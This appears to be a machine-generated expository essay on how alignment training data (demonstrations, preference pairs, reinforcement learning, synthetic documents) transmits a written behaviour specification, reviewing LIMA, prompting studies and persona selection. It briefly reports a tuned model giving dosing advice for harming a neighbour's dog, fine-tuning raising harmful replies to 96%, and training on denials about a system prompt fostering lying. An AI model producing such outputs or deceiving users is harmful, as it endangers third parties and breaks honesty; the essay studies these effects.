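# How much of a behaviour specification alignment data transmits to a language model

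## How a written specification becomes training data

A behaviour specification is a document in which a language model's developer describes how the model should behave and, often, why. OpenAI publishes one called the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes one for its Claude models, which it calls a constitution. Each company trains its models on alignment data, which is any training data meant to make a model behave as its specification describes. Neither company promises that its models will fully match the specification. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* warns at the outset that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals", and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as partly a target. Researchers disagree about how much of a specification models learn, largely because they disagree about what alignment data does to a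 model.

Joe Carlsmith, who helped write Claude's constitution, argued in a talk at Yale Law School in March 2026 that a specification is more important for "creating and grading training data" than as an instruction the model reads at the start of every conversation. OpenAI calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation", meaning that it sets out the behaviour the company wants but leaves the training method open. Neither document explains how the model is trained to behave as intended. Each kind of training data keeps some parts of a written rule and drops others.

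### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of mostly human writing. The result is called a base model. When given a question, it continues the text in whatever way its training makes likely, which could be an answer, more questions or the rest of a forum thread. All later training is called post-training, and it relies mainly on three methods.

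Supervised fine-tuning uses demonstrations, each of which pairs a prompt with a response for the model to imitate. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, give the standard objective. If π(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to response y after prompt x, training minimises the average of

−log π(y | x)

over the dataset. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its words (strictly, over fragments of words called tokens), so the polite opening contributes to the sum in the same way as the sentence that carries the decision.

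Preference optimisation uses preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, with a label for the better one. One route first fits a reward model, which learns from the labels to give any response a score, and then adjusts the language model to earn high scores without drifting far from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. For a preferred response a and a rejected response b, it minimises

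−log σ( β log [π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)] − β log [π(b | x) / π₀(b | x)] )

where π₀ is the model before this stage, β sets how strongly the method penalises departures from π₀, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. In words, training makes a more likely relative to b, measured against where the model started.

In reinforcement learning the model writes its own response and a grader scores it. The grader may be a reward model, a computer program or another language model that is given the specification. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. Nobody has to write a correct answer in advance. The method overlaps with preference optimisation, which ends with reinforcement learning when it uses a reward model.

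Midtraining comes between pretraining and post-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any intermediate phase, typically longer than fine-tuning and shorter than pretraining, with more specialised data such as code or mathematics. The use of midtraining for alignment is newer. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment midtraining as training a base model on documents that look like pretraining text but contain facts, rules or motives meant to influence later behaviour. The documents have no user or assistant in them. Anthropic's researchers call a closely related technique synthetic document fine-tuning.

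### One clause, four kinds of signal

A specification might contain the clause "do not help a user deceive a third party", along with a reason (the third party is absent from the conversation and cannot object) and an exception for harmless surprises such as a birthday party. Anthropic uses several kinds of data at once to train Claude on its constitution. When it announced the current version in January 2026, it listed material that helps Claude learn and understand the constitution, conversations where the constitution might be relevant, responses in line with its values, and rankings of possible responses. Claude itself writes much of this data.

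Someone or something therefore has to interpret the clause before training begins. Carlsmith makes this point about the word "ethical", which in some sense means what Claude takes it to mean while generating training data. The same is true of "deceive". If the model that writes the data treats a flattering job reference as ordinary courtesy, no example will present one as deception, whatever the clause's drafters intended.

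To turn a specification into demonstrations, a developer needs concrete cases. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic built one dataset of demonstrations. Claude took a section of the constitution, devised a scenario that would test it, drafted a user's message and revised the draft. A model then answered under a system prompt (instructions placed ahead of the conversation) that encouraged responses in line with the constitution. Finally, a new instance of Claude read the whole exchange alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit it better. Constitutional AI, an older method, works similarly. The model criticises its own first response against a set of principles, revises it, perhaps several times, and is then trained on the final revision (TDWI, 2026).

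For the invented clause, the procedure might produce a user who asks for a letter from a made-up employer confirming a salary, to show a landlord. In the demonstration, the assistant declines, points out that the landlord would be relying on a false statement, and offers to help with an honest letter and some bank statements. The demonstration keeps one verdict on one case, and a reason if the writer included one, but loses the generality of the clause. It may never use the words "third party", it leaves out the birthday exception, and it doesn't show how the clause ranks against others. It also adds features that the clause never mentioned, such as a sympathetic first line, a certain length, and an offer of alternatives at the end. These are format cues, which affect how a response looks or sounds but not what it decides, and the fine-tuning objective rewards the model for reproducing them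 too. The training data may also omit the clause itself. For another dataset, Kutasov and colleagues added guiding instructions to the system prompt while generating responses and deleted them before training, so that the model would learn the behaviour without the text that had prompted it.

A preference pair sets the refusal beside a second response that writes the landlord letter, and a labeller marks the refusal as better. In Constitutional AI the labeller is another model, which judges the pair against the principles. When the two responses match in length and tone and differ only in whether they help with the deception, the label isolates that decision in a way that a lone demonstration cannot. But the label contains no reason, so if the refusal is also longer and warmer, a preference for longer, warmer responses explains the label just as well. The Model Spec also prints pairs of responses.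 In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company; the compliant response supplies the plan, and the violating response first raises ethical questions about the venture. OpenAI adds a line stating what is wrong with the violating response, which an ordinary preference label doesn't include.

In reinforcement learning the clause can remain available for longer, because a grader may have its full text while scoring each new response. The grader can apply the birthday exception when a birthday comes up, and it can judge evasions that no data writer thought of. But the model receives only a number, so a refusal to write the landlord letter gets the same score whether it came from a general tendency to protect absent parties, a reaction to the word "fake", or a habit of writing responses in a form that graders score highly. OpenAI says one reason its production models fall short of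 the Model Spec is that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. If the grader misreads the clause, the model also learns to satisfy that misreading.

A document that discusses the clause keeps the most of its text. It might be a student's report on the specification, a blog post whose writer finds the clause too strict, or a short story in which an AI declines to forge a letter and the narrator explains its thinking. Kutasov and colleagues generated such documents with Claude, which proposed about a hundred document types, split them into several thousand subtypes, drafted documents for each, and passed the drafts to a new instance for rewriting. The instructions called for a range of tones, including critical ones, because realistic writing about a constitution would contain some criticism. Documents of this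 kind can include the clause's wording, its reason, its exception and arguments about all three. Apart from the stories, though, they rarely show a model having to act. Training on them makes sentences about the clause more probable, but a model could learn to recite the clause accurately and still write the letter for the landlord. A key risk of the method, according to Kutasov and colleagues, is that the model may memorise the constitution "without internalizing it".

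### Underspecification

Much of what a specification loses on its way into training data is lost through underspecification, which means that several different policies fit the data equally well. A policy is a rule that determines what to do in each situation. Baines and colleagues built an example in which a model plays a dispatcher who must choose one of five ships for a trading run, either by profit or by a charter of seven clauses. In one of their training sets, they arranged every scenario so that both criteria led to the same ship. A model that imitates these demonstrations perfectly might be following either criterion, and another ten thousand demonstrations of the same kind would not help determine which. That would require a scenario in which the charter and profit lead to different ships.

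Baines and colleagues distinguish underspecification from poor coverage, where the training data contains nothing like a situation that later arises. For the invented clause, a dataset with no examples of surprise parties has poor coverage. A dataset full of landlord letters is underspecified even about landlord letters, since a model could refuse them all because they are deceptive, because they are illegal, or because they involve money.

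Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares training data to precedent and asks what happens when past cases support several rules equally. A judge chooses among them by appeal to justice, policy or principle, and then gives reasons. The parallel is only partial, because in training the model's existing tendencies and the quirks of the training method determine the choice, and no written opinion explains it.

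Well-chosen examples reduce the problem but are hard to write. When OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complained that many of the new examples had "overdetermined answers" and so failed to teach what the document requires in difficult cases. The landlord letter has the same defect, because almost any decent rule forbids it. A model's response to a user who wants help hiding a diagnosis from an anxious parent would show much more about which rule the model had learned.

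*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the same revision drops most of the Model Spec's style rules. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that the purpose is for models to exercise good judgment in situations their instructions do not explicitly address. Anthropic gave a similar reason for replacing its earlier list of standalone principles with a document in which it explains its reasoning. Both approaches depend on models learning something broader than the behaviour demonstrated in training.

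### Three positions and three tests

One view, best known from the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, is that alignment data teaches little more than a response format, because the base model already has the knowledge and abilities that the responses draw on. A second view is that alignment data makes one of the behaviour patterns learned in pretraining the default, without teaching a new one. This is called mode selection, and it resembles the way evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis among several in Bayesian inference. The third view is that alignment data changes the model's values.

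In this dispute, a value is a standard that guides choices across many situations, and it is measured by what the model does when two such standards conflict. This definition is stricter than some others in the field. Bhatia and colleagues, for instance, measure a model's value on a topic such as immigration by how often its answers support, oppose or stay neutral on it. A model could have a steady stance by that measure and still abandon it as soon as keeping it meant giving up something else.

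After training on a few thousand cases like the landlord letter, a model refuses to write such letters. If the format view is right, it has learned what a refusal looks like and when one usually appears. If mode selection is right, it now answers by default as the kind of honest professional common in its pretraining text. If its values have changed, it now cares about not deceiving people outside the conversation for its own sake, which should affect its answers even when the user is sympathetic and the lie would be convenient. The refusals look alike in all three cases, so researchers have to alter the training or test the model in new situations to tell which explanation is right.

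Researchers have three main ways to measure how much of a specification the data transmits. They can change the number of examples and watch for saturation, the point after which more examples no longer raise a given score. They can corrupt the labels, either by flipping a share of them so that the worse response counts as the better one, or by shuffling them at random. They can also test the model out of distribution, in situations unlike any in the training data.

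| Test | Format | Mode selection | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| More examples | Early saturation, since a format is quick to learn | Early saturation if the character was common in pretraining, later if it was rare | Continued gains, above all where standards conflict |
| Corrupted labels | Little damage while the responses still look right | Little damage while most labels favour the same character, then an abrupt change | Damage that grows with the share of wrong labels |
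| Situations left out | The style carries over and the decisions revert to those of the base model | The model acts as the selected character would, unrequested traits included | The model applies the trained standard, even at a cost |

These predictions follow from the pure form of each position, which few researchers hold. Early saturation fits both the format view and mode selection, so counting examples will rarely decide between those two. Corrupted labels can be hard to interpret, because flipping the label on a pair of nearly identical responses changes very little under any of the three views. Left-out situations separate the positions best, provided that the format view, the selected character and the trained standard would each lead to a different response. For the invented clause, this requires a case where an honest professional would probably tell the lie but the clause forbids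 it.

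## The view that alignment data teaches format

The best-known version of the format view is the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. According to the hypothesis, a model gains its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Alignment data would then do little more than make a base model pick a helpful reply from among the continuations it could already produce. If so, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant, and Zhou and colleagues tested this prediction.

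The hypothesis makes one claim about where a model's knowledge comes from and another about what alignment adds, and evidence for one need not support the other. The second matters more for a specification, because developers rarely need post-training to teach a model what deception is, but they do need it to affect what the model does when a user asks for help deceiving someone. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) objects that "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" have no precise definitions, and proposes a measure of task complexity to replace them.

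### LIMA

Zhou and colleagues assembled 1,000 demonstrations. They took 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for creative writing and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted varied prompts but uniform responses, so they dropped Stack Exchange answers that were very short, very long or in the first person, and often began their own answers by acknowledging the question. They fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on these demonstrations without preference pairs or reinforcement learning.

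Crowd workers compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's response as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. LIMA lost most comparisons with GPT-4 and Claude, the two strongest products of April 2023, but came much closer than its small fine-tuning set would suggest. It also did better than the same base model trained on 52,000 demonstrations from the Alpaca dataset. Zhou and colleagues read 50 of LIMA's responses and judged half to be excellent and six to be failures. One group of authors wrote training prompts and another wrote most of the test prompts, but they acknowledge "significant contact" between the groups beforehand, so the test was not fully independent of the training data.

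To find out which properties of the data mattered, the team trained a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade its helpfulness from 1 to 6. The model scored higher when trained on two thousand varied Stack Exchange examples than on two thousand wikiHow articles, all of which answer "how to" questions. Removing the quality filters lowered the score by about half a point. Using up to sixteen times as much filtered Stack Exchange data made no difference.

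This last result is the best-known case of early saturation, but the grading scale helped to produce it. ChatGPT was instructed to give a 6 rather than a 5 for clear organisation, with explicit headings, bullet points or numbered lists. A score whose top grade depends on layout will tend to level off once the model has learned that layout, even where accuracy on tasks such as mathematics would keep rising as a power law in the number of examples.

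Small additions to the data had large effects when they supplied a format it lacked. The 1,000 examples contained no conversations with more than one exchange, and in ten live conversations LIMA failed on 15 of 42 turns. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues and retrained the model, it failed on 1 of 46, and the share of excellent turns rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Six examples with requirements about structure had a similar effect. They enabled the model to write a marketing plan under the headings a user had asked for, although none of the six was a marketing plan. Thirty dialogues could hardly have taught a model to converse from scratch, so the ability must have come largely from pretraining.

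The results on safety were weaker. Thirteen of the 1,000 demonstrations showed full or partial refusals. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It had learned to write refusals, as it did when asked for a celebrity's address, but it often failed to write one when the bad intent was implicit. When a user planned to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog and wanted it to "look natural", LIMA recommended an antihistamine and went on to give dosing guidelines. The user wanted help deceiving a third party, much like the tenant with the made-up salary letter.

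### Assistants made by prompting

If a base model lacks only a format, a prompt should be able to supply it without training. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* with a fixed prompt of about 1,000 tokens, containing a system prompt and three questions with example answers. The questions were about renewable energy, how a detective could get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and how to torture a friend who had stolen money. The answers had an engaging opening, a list of points where useful, and a short summary. The answer to the torture question raised the ethical problem and offered constructive suggestions instead.

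GPT-4 and ChatGPT then graded responses to 1,000 instructions from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. Mistral 7B with the prompt averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for its developer's fine-tuned version. Llama 2 70B with the prompt scored 4.74, against 4.67 for the official chat version. The prompt worked less well on the smaller Llama 2 7B, mainly because the prompted model scored 4.29 on safety, while the chat version scored 5.00. Using eight examples instead of three raised the safety score to 4.97 but lowered every other score.

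The parity did not hold up well on a different benchmark. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) used MT-Bench, which asks a question and then a follow-up. The base version of GPT-4 scored 6.50 with the prompt, against 8.99 for the released GPT-4, and Llama 3 70B scored 6.40 against 8.74. The gap was much wider on the follow-up questions. Some of it was due to format, since two-turn examples in the prompt raised the follow-up score of Llama 3.1 8B from 5.31 to 6.44, but the official tuned version scored 7.73. Zhao and colleagues also found that some of the apparent success came from the settings for choosing each next word. With those settings, one Mistral base model scored 6.52 with no examples and 6.99 with three.

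Besides format, the prompt also contained a short behaviour specification, because its system prompt told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless and allowed it to refuse. Removing these rules hardly changed the MT-Bench scores, but MT-Bench measures the quality of answers to ordinary requests, so the scores are little evidence of whether the rules affected refusals.

### How many tokens change

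Lin and colleagues also measured how tuning changes a model's choice of tokens within a response. They had a tuned model write a full response, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same request and text so far, and recorded how highly it ranked the tuned model's token. On average, 77.7% of the tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. Across three pairs of base and tuned models, only 5% to 7% of tokens ranked below the top three. In an answer about a dog breed, the base model would also have chosen the name "Chihuahua" and most of the facts about the dog's size. The lower-ranked tokens were mostly words such as "Thank", "However", "Here", "sorry" and "cannot".

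Lin and colleagues class most of these words as stylistic, but "cannot" may be the word that decides whether the user gets help. The method also has the base model predict each word after the tuned model's earlier words. Once a response to the tenant begins "I can't write that letter", a base model will probably go on to give sensible reasons. A few words would then be attributed to alignment and the rest to pretraining, although those few words determined whether the landlord would be deceived. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, make a similar point about chess: a weak program may agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but working out which of the other moves to change, and how, could still be very complicated.

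Recent work on reinforcement learning in mathematics shows that training can change few of a model's token choices and still greatly change what the model achieves. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared a base model with versions trained by two methods and found almost no change at more than 83% of positions under one method and more than 98% under the other. Inserting a small share of the trained model's choices into the base model's text recovered the gains in accuracy, and inserting a similarly small number of the base model's choices into the trained model's text removed them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), also using mathematical text, traced about half of the total shift to the 5% of tokens where the model had been least certain. The Qwen team's results still support the claim about pretraining, because training mostly moved probability between tokens that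 were already plausible under the base model.

The count also depends on the training method. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) compared full fine-tuning with low-rank fine-tuning, which approximates the changes to a model's weights with far fewer trainable numbers. Low-rank fine-tuning mainly changed how sentences began. Full fine-tuning on the same datasets changed tokens throughout the response and made the models less accurate, partly because they copied details from training examples on similar subjects. So alignment data can transmit content as well as format, although in these experiments the content often introduced errors.

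### Training on responses alone

The pairing of instructions with responses might seem to be what teaches a model to do as it is told. Hewitt and colleagues removed it. They took the LIMA data, including the dialogues, replaced every instruction with an empty string and minimised the average of

−log π(response | empty string)

so that the model saw what good responses look like but not which requests they answered. A language model then judged the results against models trained on the complete pairs, with a 50% win rate meaning equal quality. Llama 2 7B won 43.3% of comparisons after training on responses alone, and the untrained base model won 2.4%. With OLMo 7B the figures were 43.7% and 4.7%. OLMo is the more informative case because its developers did not deliberately put instruction data into pretraining, whereas Llama 2's pretraining data may have contained some.

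Hewitt and colleagues' explanation is that a base model already tends to match responses to requests, and training on responses makes answers in general more likely. In their test, the Llama 2 base model gave the correct response a higher probability than the response to a random other instruction 80.4% of the time, slightly more often than the instruction-tuned version did. However, the base model may give both responses a lower probability than text that is not an answer, such as a second question. Training raises the probability of answers, and the existing match then makes the right answer the most likely one. Crude hand-written rules can have some of the same effect. Hewitt and colleagues wrote three, which made the model more likely to stop as its response grew longer, penalised repeated words and adjusted the probabilities of 15 particular words. With these rules and no training, Llama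 2 7B won 24.4% of comparisons.

Another of their experiments is harder to reconcile with the idea that models learn the format of their training data. A version of Llama 2 7B trained only on poems gave ordinary answers to requests for other things, and won 22.9% of comparisons. A version trained only on school mathematics problems also gave ordinary answers, though it often ended them with the four hash signs and a number that marked the final answer in its training data. These models had learned to answer requests, but they mostly kept the trained format for requests that resembled the training data. Only the version trained on chess games used its format for nearly every question, responding with a list of moves.

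Response-only training also suggests what a specification can leave to pretraining. Suppose a developer trained a model on a mixture of refusals and helpful letters, with the requests deleted. The model would have to decide which requests to refuse based on its pretraining. It would probably handle commonly refused requests fairly well, but it couldn't learn an unusual exception the developer had written, because the data wouldn't show which requests the exception covers.

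### What the output layer can reproduce

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, looked for a boundary between superficial and deeper changes inside the model. A language model converts the text so far into a list of numbers, h, and a final matrix W turns h into a score for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues froze everything in the base model that computes h. They trained only an addition to the matrix, ΔW, so that the scores became

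(W + ΔW)h

and they adjusted ΔW until the resulting probabilities were as close as possible to those of the official chat model. They call whatever ΔW can reproduce superficial, because the base model still processes the text exactly as before.

For Llama 2 7B, the results were:

| Test | Base model | Base model with ΔW | Official chat model | Base model tuned on LIMA data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
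| Mathematics problems solved | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% | 5.8% |
| Answers both truthful and informative | 34% | 66% | 68% | 42% |
| Toxicity score | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| Harmful requests that drew the most harmful rating | 66% | 0% | 0% | 84% |

Across the 7B and 13B models, ΔW reproduced all of the improvement in safety and toxicity, 78% in truthfulness and 58% in mathematics. In one example of the shortfall in mathematics, the modified base model was asked to total a bakery bill. It adopted the chat model's opening and orderly layout and worked out three correct subtotals, but added them up to $894 instead of $694. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model on a small dataset, which raised its rate of harmful responses from 0% to 96%. Attaching a variant of the extracted layer reduced the rate to 8%.

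On this evidence, safety is the most superficial part of alignment, but "superficial" here covers more than style. Because h already reflects what the user has asked for, a change to the final matrix can link a dangerous request to the words of a refusal. The experiment suggests that the base model could already tell the harmful requests in the test from other requests, and that alignment only had to connect this distinction to a different response, a small change to the network that determines whether the user gets help.

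The LIMA column supports the same conclusion. Fine-tuning on LIMA's well-presented answers made the 7B model more harmful than the base model, presumably because a model that has learned to answer requests will also answer harmful ones. A general assistant format was therefore not enough to make the model safe. However, the tests were fairly easy for ΔW, since Chen and colleagues trained it on other questions from the same four collections. They did not test how the model responds when the harm is hidden or when refusing has a downside.

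### Style in preference optimisation

Most of this evidence comes from demonstrations or comparisons with finished chat models. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, studied preference optimisation directly. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which researchers can label with a concept such as list formatting or honesty. They froze the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 and trained a small adapter on preference pairs. The adapter could affect the model only by turning features up or down, so the researchers could see which ones it used.

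The adapter raised the share of active features that concerned style, such as punctuation and lists, by 155% in the smaller model and 256% in the larger one. It lowered the share that concerned alignment, such as ethics, safety and honesty, by 44% and 54%. Because a feature can be active without having much effect, Ferrao and colleagues also cancelled the adapter's changes to one group of features at a time. In the smaller model, cancelling the style changes raised the training loss from 2.58 to 5.12, while cancelling the alignment changes raised it only to 2.63. The difference was smaller in the larger model, where the loss rose from 2.46 to 3.21 for style and 2.67 for alignment. When they retrained the adapter without access to style features, scores on a truthfulness test rose from 56.1 to 60.1 in the smaller model, but only from 62.1 to 62.8 in the larger one.

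Preference optimisation strengthened style features more than alignment-related ones in this experiment, but several limitations make it hard to generalise the result to ordinary training. Both Gemma models had already been instruction-tuned, which may have taught them much of the alignment content. The adapter acted on a single layer and badly damaged the models' writing, with the 9B model's win rate on open-ended requests falling from 34.7% to 0.2%. The classifier that sorted features into style and alignment agreed only moderately with human labels. The preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, a general-purpose dataset, rather than from a specification. If the pairs were matched for style, as with two replies to the tenant that differ only in whether the assistant helps, strengthening style features would reduce the training loss much less.

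### The objection that raters reward style

Much of the case for the hypothesis rests on ratings by people or language models, and these ratings can be misleading. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models on up to 150 million tokens of data, mostly conversations with ChatGPT. Crowd workers judged about 70% of the best model's responses to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. Yet on a test of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15 after this training, compared with 31 for ChatGPT. The models had picked up ChatGPT's style of presentation. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model did so 13% of the time before this training and 81% after, almost as often as a second response from ChatGPT. The share of responses with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Raters who lacked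 expert knowledge or time to check the responses missed the errors.

This is a serious problem for LIMA's main results, which came from crowd workers and GPT-4 comparing responses. GPT-4 largely agreed with the crowd workers, but a high preference rate does not show that 1,000 examples brought out all the ability a user would want. The problem also applies to the scores for prompted base models, though less to the mathematics and safety tests that Chen and colleagues used.

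A defender of the hypothesis can reply that the objection discredits the measurements more than the idea. If the hypothesis is true, large amounts of imitation data should change a model's style and leave its knowledge almost untouched. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of a model's capabilities and that fine-tuning helps the model extract what it knows. In their experiments, a larger base model improved the results far more than additional imitation data did. The reply is convincing about general knowledge but less so about behaviour, because the imitation models also became less toxic as they learned to abstain the way ChatGPT does. Gudibande and colleagues describe this as inheriting the teacher's safety "style", but declining a request that the model would previously have answered is also a change in what the model decides to do.

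### What the hypothesis implies about values

The hypothesis refers to knowledge, capabilities and formats but not to values, so its implications for values depend on how much the word "format" covers. On a narrow reading, "format" means layout, length, tone and stock phrases, and alignment data would not change the base model's choices. Models trained on two datasets with the same style should then make the same choices in new conflicts between honesty and loyalty to the user, even if the datasets give opposite verdicts on whether to help a tenant deceive a landlord. The narrow reading already has trouble with much simpler cases. The Llama 2 base models often gave the most harmful kind of response to requests for which the chat models never did, and a change in tone cannot account for that difference.

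A broad reading of "format" includes which requests a model refuses. This reading fits the safety results but gives up much of what made the hypothesis distinctive. Pretraining text contains refusals by cautious professionals, anxious bureaucrats and people who care about the person being deceived. Format in this broad sense doesn't determine which of these the model will resemble when a request is unfamiliar.

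Both readings imply that a small amount of alignment data can only work with distinctions the model learned in pretraining. A few demonstrations might be enough to teach the rule against deceiving third parties, and even its birthday exception, because people often write about both. They should not be enough to teach an invented standard, such as the seven-clause shipping charter that Baines and colleagues wrote. If a model learned such a charter from a few hundred demonstrations and then applied it correctly in unfamiliar conflicts, that would be evidence against the hypothesis. The hypothesis doesn't predict how firmly a model will hold to a familiar standard. For example, it is compatible with a model that refuses to write the landlord letter in every ordinary case, whether or not that model would write it for a tenant who is about to become homeless.

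## The view that alignment data selects a character the model already has

To predict text well, a base model has to anticipate what a cautious lawyer, a bored teenager or a forger would write next. On the mode-selection view, alignment data selects which of these characters gives the assistant's answers. The developer doesn't have to teach the character's habits one by one, because they already occur together in the pretraining text. A few examples of refusing to forge letters could therefore lead the model to adopt a whole outlook that the examples never showed, including parts the developer never asked for.

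Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out this view in full in *The Persona Selection Model*. They distinguish the language model, which learns in pretraining to simulate real people, fictional characters and AI systems, from the Assistant, the character whose lines the model writes when a user talks to it. Post-training refines the Assistant's traits. On one version of the account, the model itself has no goals, just as the laws of physics have none. Marks and colleagues do not claim that the idea is original, and other writers had discussed it since at least 2022.

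To predict what a training example will do, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give that response to that prompt. Suppose a developer wants a model to keep its system prompt confidential. The demonstrations could show the assistant saying that it has no idea what its system prompt is, or that it can't share the text. Both responses keep the secret, but the first is a lie, so Marks and colleagues expect training on it to make the Assistant more willing to lie in general. They also cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no demonstrations of this. If training data is evidence about a character, a description can teach a behaviour just as a demonstration can.

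### The arithmetic of selection

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, worked out the mathematics for in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. After the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". Xie and colleagues explain this by supposing that each pretraining document has a hidden concept, such as the usual order of facts in a short biography, which the model must infer to predict the rest. Its prediction is then an average over concepts:

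p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

As examples accumulate, the second factor concentrates on one concept. Xie and colleagues proved that this happens when the probabilities of the examples under the right concept differ enough from those under any other concept to outweigh how unusual it is for a prompt to string unrelated sentences together. They also trained small models on artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, but the models failed when the prompts came from concepts absent from pretraining.

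The same reasoning applies to characters. Let A and B be two modes and D a set of n demonstrations, each a prompt x with a response y. Bayes' rule gives P(A | D) = P(A) × P(D | A) / P(D), and the corresponding expression for B. Dividing one by the other cancels P(D). If the demonstrations are independent once the character is fixed, and the prompts are equally likely under both characters, what remains is

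P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × Π [P(yᵢ | xᵢ, A) / P(yᵢ | xᵢ, B)]

The odds after training equal the odds before training multiplied by one likelihood ratio for each demonstration.

In the example of the tenant who wants a false salary letter, let A be an honest professional and B a character who writes whatever the user asks for. Suppose the base model starts with odds of 10,000 to 1 against A, and A is ten times as likely as B to produce each demonstrated refusal.

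| Demonstrations | Odds of A to B | Probability of A, if these are the only two modes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 4 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 6 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 8 | 10,000 to 1 | 99.99% |

The first two demonstrations hardly change the model's behaviour, the next four change it almost completely, and those after the eighth make no practical difference to which character the model adopts. A very unlikely character can therefore become the default after a few examples, which is why, on this view, a small dataset such as LIMA's could matter so much.

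Character C refuses to write the letter only because forging an employer's letter is illegal, and has no objection to lawful deception. A and C refuse the landlord letters with the same probability, so every likelihood ratio between them is 1. However many letters the developer adds, the odds of A to C remain what they were after pretraining. A single demonstration about hiding a diagnosis from an anxious parent could shift those odds, because hiding it is deceptive but usually legal.

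In Xie and colleagues' analysis, concepts that the examples cannot tell apart do little harm, because they lead to similar outputs. But that result applies to test questions of the same kind as the examples, whereas a specification is supposed to cover other kinds too.

### Where real models depart from the formula

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a version of this formula to real models. They gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of someone with a particular personality, such as a psychopathic one, answering yes or no when asked whether they would say a given statement. As the number of examples grew, the share of answers matching the personality rose slowly, then fast, then levelled off, as in the table above. On held-out data, the fitted formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98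 with the model's actual probabilities. Steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activity, also shifted the curve, as changing the prior odds would.

The evidence grew more slowly than the simple product implies, roughly as n raised to a power below 1. If that power were one half, the honest professional would need 16 demonstrations to reach even odds and 64 to reach 10,000 to 1, instead of the 4 and 8 that the simple formula gives. Other results also suggest that in-context learning is only approximately Bayesian. The order of the examples should not matter if their effects simply multiply, but Xie and colleagues changed accuracy by 10 to 40% by rearranging the same four examples. *AutoElicit* (2024) also cites evidence that language models violate the martingale property, which roughly requires that a model's predictions not drift, on average, as it conditions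 on its own output.

All of this concerns examples in a prompt, whereas alignment data changes the weights. Marks and colleagues consider the stronger claim that fine-tuning works like conditioning, with training examples as the evidence, and judge it somewhat too strong. Gradient training moves the weights in small steps towards lower loss. How far they move depends on the learning rate and the number of passes over the data, whereas under Bayes' rule, each piece of evidence counts once. Bayes' rule also can't raise the probability of a hypothesis that started at zero, while gradient training may be able to build something new. Marks and colleagues cite work in which small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to learn to solve them from scratch, but they also cite a study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes.

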